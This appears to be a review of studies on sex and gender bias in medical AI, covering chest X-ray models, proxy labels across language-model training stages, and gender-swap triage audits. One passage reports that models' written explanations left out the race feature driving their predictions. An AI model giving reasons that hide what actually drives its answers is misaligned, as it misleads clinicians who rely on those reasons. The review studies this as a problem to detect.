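The models' ranking of patients was rarely the problem. Seven of the eight exceptions in PadChest were models for detecting an enlarged heart, and those worked better for women. Mixing hospitals can create false differences. When the team pooled all the patients, 28 of the 117 models showed a gap between the sexes in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients. The study could have missed small differences, since an AUC gap typically had to exceed about 0.035 to be distinguishable from chance.

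These results make it unlikely that women's chest X-rays are much harder for models to read. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* notes, however, that breast tissue, body size and posture could produce marks that a model mistakes for disease.

Another 2026 study, *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, did find a gap in ranking. Haupt and colleagues trained pneumonia-detection networks on 26,684 X-rays from the NIH collection and tested them on 500 women and 500 men, half of each with pneumonia. The AUC was 0.837 for women and 0.882 for men, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*. The networks also wrongly flagged 29% of women without pneumonia, compared with 22% of men without it. Giving women lower scores would have reduced false alarms among them, so it can't explain this pattern.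 However, with 500 patients of each sex, an AUC gap of 0.045 is close to what chance alone could produce.

### Sex as an image shortcut

One reason a model might score women lower is that it can infer a patient's sex from the image. A chest X-ray shows breast tissue and body size, which are proxies for sex even if the file doesn't record it. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) tried to predict each patient's sex from the internal features of a network trained to diagnose disease. The AUC was 0.93, higher than for age (0.82) or race (0.77).

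A network that has picked up sex can use it as a shortcut, meaning a clue that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women in the training data have a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease given the shadow is:

men: (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%

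women: (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) = 31%

At a 40% threshold, the model flags the man but not the woman, although their X-rays look the same. If it could not infer sex, and the data had equal numbers of women and men, it would score both at 41% and flag them.

Whether the shortcut is a mistake depends on where the 10% came from. If the disease really is half as common in women, the woman's lower score is calibrated, though the model will still miss ill women more often than ill men. If doctors failed to record half of women's cases, her true chance is also 50%, and the shortcut has introduced label bias into a model whose only input is images.

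Real datasets contain many label differences between women and men that models could use as such shortcuts. In PadChest, women are labeled "normal" about 20 percentage points more often than men, and men have signs of COPD, a chronic lung disease, about 16 points more often, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026). Smoking habits could explain much of the difference in COPD. The labels alone can't show whether doctors also missed cases in women.

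A model that can infer sex does not necessarily use it. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, sex was the easiest characteristic to predict but had the smallest performance gap, 1.6 points compared with 8.7 for race. Diseases were about equally common in women and men in those data, so knowing a patient's sex would not have helped the network much. Stronger evidence comes from comparing models. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* linked models' ability to predict demographics to unequal performance across groups. Its senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, is quoted in Lab Manager as saying that nobody had made this link before. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) reported sex bias from shortcuts in photoacoustic tomography, which uses light and sound to image tissue.

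Systems that combine images with text may use other shortcuts. The title of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) indicates that some can answer questions about an X-ray without relying on it. If such a system performs differently for women and men, the cause may not be in the image.

### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Developers can try to remove the shortcut with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's sex from the first network's features, and the first network is penalised when the prediction is correct. Haupt and colleagues combined this with equal sampling of women and men. The gaps in AUC and false alarms shrank, and overall accuracy held up. But the networks became better at detecting pneumonia in men than in women, and the gap in the share of cases detected grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage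 points, which would be worse for a triage tool.

A correction that works in one place may also fail elsewhere. Lotfinia and colleagues describe research by Yang and colleagues on X-rays, skin images and eye scans, which found that models corrected to be fair on data like their training data were not consistently fair on new datasets. One possible reason, based on the Bayes example, is that a correction tuned where men have twice women's rate of disease offsets a difference that may be absent or reversed at another hospital. Scanners and the mix of ages also vary between hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to test a "debiased" model on its own patients before relying on it.

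If a model ranks patients well, changing the threshold is simpler than retraining, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group first. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds because estimates for small groups are unreliable, the number of thresholds multiplies as developers combine sex with race and age, and equalising both error rates can require deliberately worsening the results for one group.

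The first two objections are weaker when sex is the only attribute considered, since both groups are large and nearly every file records sex. It is harder to know whether women's lower scores come from missed diagnoses, which a lower threshold would partly correct, or from a real difference in disease.

### Labels taken from radiology reports

All of this assumes that the test labels are right. For the big X-ray collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and researchers commonly count a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that developers had validated the software overall but had not checked whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a related objection by Bernhardt and colleagues, who argued that differences in label quality and disease prevalence complicate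 any study of underdiagnosis.

Incorrect labels could exaggerate a gap. Suppose the labelling software wrongly marks some healthy people as ill, and they make up 10% of women labelled ill and 5% of men labelled ill. A perfect model would call these people healthy, so it would appear to miss 10% of illness in women and 5% in men.

They could also hide one, because a model that repeats radiologists' omissions gets credit for correct answers.

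*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, reports that Glocker and colleagues found performance on "no finding" in CheXpert to be 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups, at a threshold that wrongly cleared 20% of all ill patients. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, that team also resampled test sets to correct for differences between the groups in race, age and how common disease was, and some differences in error rates shrank. Resampling does not change the patients' labels, however.

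*From Detection to Mitigation* examined the labels more directly by measuring how often radiologists disagreed. Disagreement was generally low and similar across groups, with the largest difference by age, and the paper concludes that noisy labels are probably not a major cause of the gaps it found. This gives some reassurance about random error, but radiologists would also agree if they all overlooked the same signs in women. Detecting those missed signs would take a separate measure of disease, such as CT scans of the same women and men.

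## Where proxy labels enter a language model

The cost algorithm had a single label, so its auditors knew which label to examine. A general language model goes through several stages of training, each with its own label, and none of those labels is a patient's health. Not every model goes through all the stages below.

| Stage | What the model learns to match | What that stands in for |
|---|---|---|
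| Training on existing text | The next word | What is true of a disease or a patient |
| Fine-tuning on clinical records | A clinician's recorded decision | The decision the patient needed |
| Training on human ratings | The answer raters prefer | The answer that does patients most good |
| Training against a benchmark | The benchmark's answer key | The correct answer |

### The next word

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of text that people have already written. This training rewards the model as much for reproducing a common misconception as for reproducing a fact. If medical writing mostly describes a disease in women, the model learns to expect patients with that disease to be women.

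Finished models exaggerate such links. When researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it invented, compared with about 76% of real patients in American studies, and 98% of the patients it invented with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64%.

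The percentages understate these gaps. If 66% of patients are women, a woman is about twice as likely as a man to have the disease. If 97% are, she is 32 times as likely. A model that used the second ratio in diagnosis would greatly underestimate the chance that a man has rheumatoid arthritis and overestimate the chance that a woman does.

It is unclear how much of the exaggeration comes from the training text. Medical writing may over-represent typical patients, but later training, which both models had undergone, may also push a model towards its single most likely answer. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could count how often it describes each disease in women and compare that with the model's output before and after later training.

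In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), three commercial models sent young women to the emergency room less often than young men with the same headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The difference disappeared at age 65. Wong proposes that the models rely on learned associations about which diseases are common in which patients, and lower the urgency accordingly. The age pattern fits this explanation, but the experiment varied only the patient's age and gender, so it can't show where the models learned to do this.

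### Nurses' triage decisions in Bordeaux

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In medicine, those examples are often clinicians' past decisions. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) deliberately fine-tuned a model to imitate triage nurses' past decisions, hoping it would reveal the nurses' biases.

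At Bordeaux University Hospital, a nurse gives each emergency patient a level from 1 (immediate resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In its abstract, the team mentions more than 150,000 admissions. After removing level 1 patients, incomplete records and visits for conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy, the team had 144,888 visits and used half for training and half for testing.

They started from Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Each record became one passage of text, containing the patient's age, sex, vital signs and the nurse's notes. Training then adjusted the model to make the nurse's level the likeliest next word, by minimising

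−Σ log p(nurse's level | record)

This formula does not include what happened to the patient afterwards. On the test records, the model's agreement with the nurses had a weighted kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A second language model then rewrote each test record with the patient's sex reversed, changing the sex field and words such as pronouns but leaving the clinical details unchanged. Two people checked 500 of the rewritten records and found no outright failures. The team ran both versions of every record through the triage model and compared the triage levels it assigned.

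The urgency level changed in 8.4% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, but on balance women got less urgent levels. The paper's first version reported that the same presentation was about 2.1% more likely to get a less urgent level when the patient was female. Other papers have repeated that figure, including *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026).

It is about twice too high. When the team turned men into women, shifts to a less urgent level outnumbered shifts to a more urgent one by 1.3 percentage points. When they turned women into men, shifts to a more urgent level were ahead by 0.8 points. The first version added the two numbers together. But they describe the same disadvantage in two separate parts of the test set, so they should be averaged:

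(40,082 × 1.3% + 32,362 × 0.8%) / 72,444 = 1.1%

The team's revised paper also reports a gap of 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.3%). This is the difference between the roughly 4.8% of pairs in which the female version came out less urgent and the roughly 3.7% in which it came out more urgent.

The first version also included an estimate that about 220,000 women a year are undertriaged in France because of this difference. With the corrected gap, the same calculation gives about 115,000. Both estimates depend on the assumptions that nurses would react to a patient's sex exactly as the model does and that the triage level for the male version of each case was correct.

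The team repeated the test with a model trained on records from a Boston hospital. With this model, the level changed in 28% of pairs, and the average gap, calculated the same way, was about 2.2 points in the same direction.

### The nurses' bias or the model's

The study measures how a model responds to recorded sex after learning from nurses. Its results therefore reflect both the nurses' behaviour and the model's, and the data can only partly separate the two.

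The evidence suggests that the gap came mainly from the nurses. To see whether it came from Mistral NeMo's original training on general text, the team also trained a smaller model from scratch on Bordeaux records alone. On one measure of asymmetry, the two models were nearly the same (1.0 and 1.1 points). On another, the model trained from scratch showed 0.4 points, barely distinguishable from zero, while Mistral NeMo showed 1.0. General text may have added to the gap but probably wasn't its main source. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in size, design and accuracy.

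The other finding comes from the team's earlier study, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). The gap was wider when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and narrower when the nurse was more experienced. A bias absorbed from general text would be unlikely to depend on which nurse was on duty. But experienced nurses may see different patients, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

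However, a model can learn a gap in urgency between men and women even from nurses who pay no attention to sex. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded chest pain and vital signs, 30% of men and 20% of women look grey and sweaty. Nurses rate these patients as more urgent but don't record how they look. Because the model's data lack this information, it learns that men with this record tend to be more urgent, and it lowers the urgency when the sex field changes to female. Guerra-Adames and colleagues list tone of voice, agitation and visible distress among the cues missing from their data.

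The test could also miss bias. A nurse who plays down a woman's pain may describe it as milder in the note, and changing the pronouns leaves that description unchanged.

The result also can't show which triage level was right, because hospitals have no agreed standard for correct triage. Women may be undertriaged, or men overtriaged. In their revised paper, the team treats the result as a pattern in the documentation, too small to count as clinically important without further evidence. They propose asking clinicians to triage the original and swapped notes again without knowing the patient's real sex, and linking the cases to later outcomes. That seems right. Until someone does this, the 1.1% is better evidence of what a model trained on triage records will learn than of how nurses behave.

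### What raters prefer

Chatbot developers usually add a training stage based on human ratings. Raters compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts raters will like. Raters seldom know what later happened to a patient who followed the advice, so the label is their approval. If they preferred answers that reassured a worried woman but sent a man with the same complaint to hospital, the language model would learn to make the same distinction.

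Researchers mostly have to infer whether this happens. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models' judgements with physicians' on whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and their answers changed more when the researchers edited a patient's gender or tone. The researchers suggest this is because developers optimise models for general helpfulness and harmlessness without weighing clinical trade-offs, but they did not test that explanation.

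Raters' preferences could plausibly explain excess caution, because few raters would mark an answer down for suggesting a doctor's appointment. But that would push the advice for women and men in the same direction. Raters would create a gender gap only if they rewarded different advice for each. Running the same gender-swapped cases through a model before and after training on their ratings would show whether that training adds to the gap.

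Using doctors as raters is of limited help because they often disagree. In HealthBench, physicians graded models' answers in a set of health conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians and found that the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. HealthBench's developers calculated agreement differently and reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians.

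Agreement looks better in Gourabathina and colleagues' study, where individual physicians matched the majority vote of three 90.5% of the time. But if each physician's own vote counted towards that majority, a 9.5% rate of dissent means the three split two to one on about 28% of decisions.

Disagreement alone doesn't bias a label. In the HealthBench data, differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while 82% was specific to the case or unexplained. As with experts who label scans, adding more graders would average out much of that variation, but it would not remove an assumption about women that the graders share. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for many possible causes of disagreement, including specialty and the wording of the grading criteria, but did not compare cases about women with cases about men.

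### Benchmark answers that become rewards

Benchmarks are sets of test questions with an answer key. Developers increasingly use them for training too, by rewarding a model whenever its answer matches the key. A model trained this way learns the key's errors, which would otherwise only distort its test score.

In December 2025, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues traced this process in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a physician-overseen audit of MedCalc-Bench. The benchmark asks models to read a patient's case and calculate one of 55 medical scores. Writing the answer key by hand would have been slow, so the benchmark's creators had GPT-3.5 match cases to scores and GPT-4 pick out the relevant facts, then calculated the answers with scripts.

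The team used a newer model with web search to check the 1,047 test answers and judged 26.6% of them probably wrong. A separate recalculation, done without giving the model the old answers, put the share at 27.3%. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one input twice. Some questions had no answer because the case lacked the necessary facts.

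Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their results agreed with the original key 10 times and with the recalculated one 37 times. (The team chose these cases for their large disagreements, so 10 out of 50 says little about the key as a whole.)

To measure the effect on training, the team trained two identical copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions. The only difference was the key that determined the rewards. The copy trained on the original key scored 62.6% on the test questions, and the copy trained on the recalculated key scored 71.4%.

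This shows that label errors can pass through rewards into a model's answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because the team marked both copies against the recalculated key, which favoured the copy trained on answers from the same process. Training on a key with more than a quarter of its answers in doubt lowered the score by only about nine points. One likely reason is that a model can learn a mistake that a script makes every time, but not a one-off slip.

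The study is evidence for the mechanism but not for a gender gap, because it did not compare errors in women's and men's cases. Correcting the arithmetic would not remove every gender problem. If a question asks for a patient's score under the original MELD formula, the correct answer still understates how ill many women are, and rewarding that answer trains the model to repeat the understatement.

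Answer keys based on clinicians' decisions carry a similar risk. Young and Matthews measure the accuracy of triage models by their agreement with the triage levels that nurses recorded. If nurses undertriage some women, a model that rates those women correctly gets a lower score. If a developer then used that score as a reward, training would teach the model to undertriage them too.

### Gender inside the model

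Researchers can also look for gender in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ahsan and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They gave OLMo the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activations at the word "Male" from one of its middle layers. They then asked the model for an example patient with multiple sclerosis and pasted those activations in at the name of the disease. When they at least doubled the strength of the pasted activations, every invented patient was a man, and little else in the text changed.

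Activations from the word "prostate" had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other jobs the model associated with women. OLMo apparently uses much the same internal signal for a patient's stated gender, the gender a disease implies and gender outside medicine.

The signal also affects clinical answers. The team took hospital notes of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and inserted either male or female activations into OLMo. With the female activations, OLMo judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often than with the male ones. Stating the gender in the prompt had almost the same effect, 3.6 points. In one case of a patient with a worsening cough, the average position of the correct diagnosis in OLMo's list differed by about a quarter of a place between the male and female versions.

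Because the researchers changed only the activations, the experiment shows that OLMo's internal representation of gender influences its answers. It doesn't show which stage of training created the link. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the model could have learned a real difference in illness, a difference in who gets diagnosed, or a stereotype, and the activations might look the same in all three cases. To trace a gap to its source, researchers need to change one stage of training and check whether the gap changes too. The Bordeaux team did a rough version of this with a model they trained from scratch, but few researchers have tried it for gender in a general model.

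A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for such experiments. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) strengthened an internal feature associated with Black patients in two small models. The models then predicted much more often that a patient would become belligerent, but none of their explanations mentioned race as a reason. Switching the feature off reduced racial stereotypes in invented patients but was much less effective on realistic clinical tasks.

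Some corrections don't require knowing the source. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a small Llama model whether hospital discharge summaries showed that patients had each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all of them. (The summary itself stayed the same, so its pronouns may sometimes have contradicted the stated gender, which could have confused the model.)

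The correction tracks which answer the model favours from layer to layer. It reinforces preferences that grow, opposes some that stall, and makes no change when they reverse. It fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For high blood pressure, the worst affected disease, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

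## Gender-swap tests of triage and treatment advice

A gender-swap test gives a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's gender. Anyone who can send the model a question can run this test, even if they have no control over how the model is trained. The Bordeaux team ran it on their own model. Other researchers have tested models and apps that companies already offer. Some of these rate women's cases as less urgent than identical cases in men, some do the opposite, and several show no consistent difference.

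### What the test counts

For triage, the results come down to two numbers. Let F be the number of pairs in which the female version gets the less urgent level, and M the number in which the male version does. Then:

flip rate = (F + M) / all pairs

female-to-male ratio = F / M

net gap = (F − M) / all pairs

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs one model has F = 80 and M = 40, and another has F = 220 and M = 180. Their flip rates are 12% and 40%, and their ratios are 2.0 and 1.2, but both have a net gap of 4 percentage points. The net disadvantage to women is the same, although the second model's answers are far less stable. A report that gives only one of these figures can make one model look much better or worse than the other.

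As in Bordeaux, a change in advice after a gender swap doesn't show which answer was right, and gender is sometimes a good reason for different advice. For example, lower abdominal pain in a young woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a man can't have.

### Five models on Boston emergency cases

Young and Matthews ran the test on five language models in their audit, EQUITRIAGE. They took records from a Boston emergency department and turned each into a short description with the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records contain no names, so the researchers added an invented first name that matched the patient's gender and race. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a man of the same age with the same symptoms. They excluded 22 cases with sex-specific complaints, which left 9,346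 pairs. For each case, the models chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

The table gives the results with a standard prompt. The net gap is calculated from the flip rate and the ratio, and a positive value means that women were rated less urgent on balance. The "identical text" column comes from a separate run without the patient's name, age or gender.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate, identical text | Female-to-male ratio | Net gap (points) |
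|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | +4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level more than twice as often as the male version (95% confidence interval for the ratio 1.90 to 2.44). Gemini also gave the female version the less urgent level more often, but its ratio was smaller. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral were not clearly different from 1. Nemotron gave the male version the less urgent level slightly more often, but it changed its answer in so many cases that its net gap was about as large as Gemini's.

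Young and Matthews describe these effects as substantially larger than the one in Bordeaux, but they compare their ratios with a difference in percentage points. As a ratio, the Bordeaux result is about 1.3, which is close to Gemini's, and only DeepSeek's is clearly larger.

Chest pain produced the widest gaps. When swapping the patient's gender changed how urgent DeepSeek rated a chest pain case, the female version was rated less urgent 91 times and the male version 10 times. The same ratio for Gemini was 4.83. The team had also expected large gaps in psychiatric cases, but the ratios there were only 1.45 and 1.20.

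Gemini's gap was also confined to older patients. Its ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over, and GPT-4.1-Nano's rose similarly. Earlier research on real heart attacks found the opposite pattern, with the largest excess of deaths among younger women, so these models don't simply reproduce the best-known human disparity. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that the models may be more likely to generate harmless explanations, such as muscle pain or anxiety, when the patient is an older woman.

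The team also ran an outcome test, with more favourable results. Among patients DeepSeek put at the same level, the hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But this test could easily miss a gap the size of DeepSeek's. About 58% of its level 2 patients were admitted, compared with 43% at level 3, so if one in twenty of the women at level 3 really belonged at level 2, their presence would raise the admission rate for women at level 3 by less than one percentage point.

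### How much of the flip rate is noise

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same text, even on settings meant to make them consistent, so some flips happen by chance. Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5% as a sign that a model was responding to gender, and all five models exceeded it. To measure chance flips, they sent Gemini a sample of unaltered cases twice, and 2 of 499 answers (0.4%) changed. They did not repeat this check with the other four models, and they ran it through a different online service from the main test.

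A more informative check in their data compares the two versions of each case after the name, age and gender are removed. The texts are then identical, so any flip between them must be noise. Noise accounts for almost none of Gemini's 11.7% flip rate. But Mistral and Nemotron flipped more often on identical text than on gender-swapped text, so their flip rates are not evidence that they respond to gender. Nemotron has a more basic problem, since it gave the same description two different levels more than half the time.

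DeepSeek's flip rate was also about the same with and without the swap, but its lean against women can't be noise. Chance flips should go in both directions equally often, and with identical text the ratio between the two directions was exactly 1.00. The flip rate with identical text probably overstates the noise in its ordinary answers, because a case with no age is harder to classify. If 4.4 points of its 12.0% flip rate are a net shift against women, chance can explain at most the other 7.6 points.

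These comparisons suggest that the 5% threshold was the wrong standard. A tester can measure the noise directly and subtract it by sending each unchanged case to each model at least twice.

### The name or the word "female"

The main test changed both the patient's name and the stated gender. To separate their effects, Young and Matthews tested each change alone on the two models that tended to disadvantage women.

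In DeepSeek, most of the effect came from the gender word. Changing only that word and the pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, while swapping one name for another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. Making both changes together gave 2.15, so a matching name seems to strengthen the effect of the word.

Changing the gender word alone flipped 19.2% of Gemini's answers, and changing the name alone flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped only 11.7%. Neither change alone produced a bias against women. The team concludes that Gemini's bias arises only when a gendered name and a gender word together describe one person.

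A simpler explanation is that the team ran Gemini's separate tests through one online service but compared the answers with original ones from another. If the two services ran Gemini slightly differently, that would add flips to every separate test, whatever the researchers changed. Removing the name and gender altogether gave a flip rate of 18.0%, close to the other two rates, which suggests that the change of service may be responsible. DeepSeek's result is more trustworthy because all its tests used the same service.

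DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25 when the team removed the name and gender but kept the age. In this test they compared each stripped case with the original, which still stated the gender, so the 1.25 may only reflect the effect of adding the name and gender. It doesn't establish their conclusion that age carries some of the remaining bias.

### Instructions meant to reduce bias

The team also tried two changes to the prompt. The first added an instruction to judge only clinical severity and ignore age, gender, race and name. The second added an instruction to work through the complaint, vital signs and likely resource needs before choosing a level. The table shows the net gap against women in percentage points, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

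| Model | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.4 | +4.1 | +8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.7 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | +0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's gender bias without lowering its agreement with the nurses. It barely changed DeepSeek, the most biased model. GPT-4.1-Nano had shown little bias, but with the instruction it became about as biased against men as DeepSeek was against women, and its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

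Step-by-step reasoning did more harm. It lowered agreement with the nurses for all five models and raised the flip rate to between 47% and 64% for four of them. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but the model flipped so much more often that its net gap nearly doubled.

Gemini's gap disappeared only because it put 93% of patients at level 1 (immediate resuscitation). Young and Matthews suggest that models asked to list risk factors treat each one as a reason for more urgency. Parsing errors could also explain the result. The prompt numbered its steps and the team capped the length of answers, so a program looking for the chosen level might sometimes have picked up a stray "1" from an unfinished answer. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

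Removing the name, age and gender guarantees that both versions get the same treatment, apart from noise. Doing so slightly lowered Gemini's agreement with the nurses (weighted kappa), from 0.598 to 0.584. DeepSeek's agreement fell more, from 0.535 to 0.446, probably in part because age matters in triage. Gender is harder to hide in real notes, where other details can reveal it.

### One headache, three ages

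EQUITRIAGE covers thousands of cases but shows little about why a model's answers changed. Wong's headache study instead tested a single complaint closely. The patient has had a headache for two weeks despite painkillers, along with blurred vision and morning nausea, which together suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong gave these symptoms to each model 30 times for each combination of age and gender, and asked for a diagnosis, a severity score and an action. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room rather than a doctor's appointment or self-care.

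| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gaps at age 25 are far larger than those in EQUITRIAGE. The models gave all the patients similar severity scores, between about 7 and 9 out of 10, so the gaps can't be explained just by the models rating young women's symptoms as mild.

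Wong attributes the difference in advice to "diagnostic substitution". Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is raised pressure around the brain with no tumour or other visible cause, and it is five to nine times as common in women, mostly of childbearing age. On this account, the models attribute a young woman's symptoms to IIH and recommend an ordinary appointment, but they list a tumour as a possibility for a young man and so recommend the emergency room. At 65, IIH is unlikely in either sex, and the gap closes.

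The account fits the ages well but not all the diagnoses. Gemini mentioned a tumour or other mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women, whom it never sent to the emergency room, but for only 73% of the 65-year-old women, whom it nearly always sent there. The IIH label matches Gemini's triage advice better, since it appeared for every 25-year-old woman, 77% of the 25-year-old men and no one aged 65.

Claude, by contrast, named IIH for all the 25-year-olds of both sexes, so IIH alone can't explain why it advised emergency care for nearly all of the men and hardly any of the women. It did mention a tumour in 96.7% of its answers for the men. But among the 38-year-olds, Claude named IIH for 87% of the women and still advised all of them to go to the emergency room.

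GPT-5.4-mini named idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) for 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a much smaller gap than the 60-point difference in emergency referrals. It mentioned a tumour for 10 of the 30 men and none of the women, but referred 20 of the men to emergency care, so at least half of those referrals did not mention a tumour.

Gender clearly changed both the diagnoses and the referrals, but these figures don't show that one caused the other. A direct test would state the diagnosis in the prompt and change only the gender. If the gap in referrals disappeared, that would be good evidence for Wong's account. Another useful check would be to ask for the action before the diagnosis.

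The abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for all three models at age 25, but the paper's table gives 0.011 for Gemini. That passes Wong's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons, but would fail one that corrected for all nine comparisons of women with men in the table. More importantly, the 30 runs are repeated answers about one patient. They show that a model responds consistently to this wording, but a different description of the headache might produce a much smaller gap or none.

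Wong did not ask doctors what the right answer was, so the study can't show whether men or women got better advice. Many of the answers given to women recommended an urgent doctor's appointment, so the practical difference is smaller than the percentages suggest. Still, IIH can cause permanent loss of sight, so a higher chance of IIH is a weak reason to wait. Wong seems right that urgency should depend on how bad the plausible causes are, not only on which is most likely.

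### Mental health referrals, scans and pain relief

Researchers have also applied the method to decisions after triage. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) asked nine models four questions about each of 500 invented emergency cases: whether the case was urgent, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether to assess their mental health. Each case had one version with no personal description and 23 with labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "transgender woman". The final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

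The gender findings in the 2024 analysis mostly concern transgender patients. Across the nine models, transgender men and women were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely than the undescribed patient to get an urgent rating. The models also recommended admission for them more often.

The largest effect was on recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o recommended one 40.6% more often for transgender men than for the undescribed patient. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their lower back lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment only when the description identified the patient as transgender or included a sexual orientation. Two physicians who reviewed cases of this kind found no clinical reason for an assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models in the larger study recommended mental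 health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, a category that combines gender identity with sexual orientation.

Models were more likely to rate Black and homeless patients as urgent, and they recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. These results don't show how the models treat women compared with men. The 2024 analysis compares each group with a patient with no demographic description, and its main results include no general difference between women and men. The 1.7 million answers therefore don't prove that language models undertreat women.

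In a later paper, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues tested LLMs on 100 invented cases of dizziness with 33 different descriptions of the patient. The largest differences were again in mental health referrals.

There is less evidence on treatment for women specifically. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes a test of three Chinese models, Qwen, Baichuan and Ernie, in which Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. This matches a common complaint about human doctors. Whether such biases appeared, and how large they were, varied between models and tasks.

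### Models that favour women

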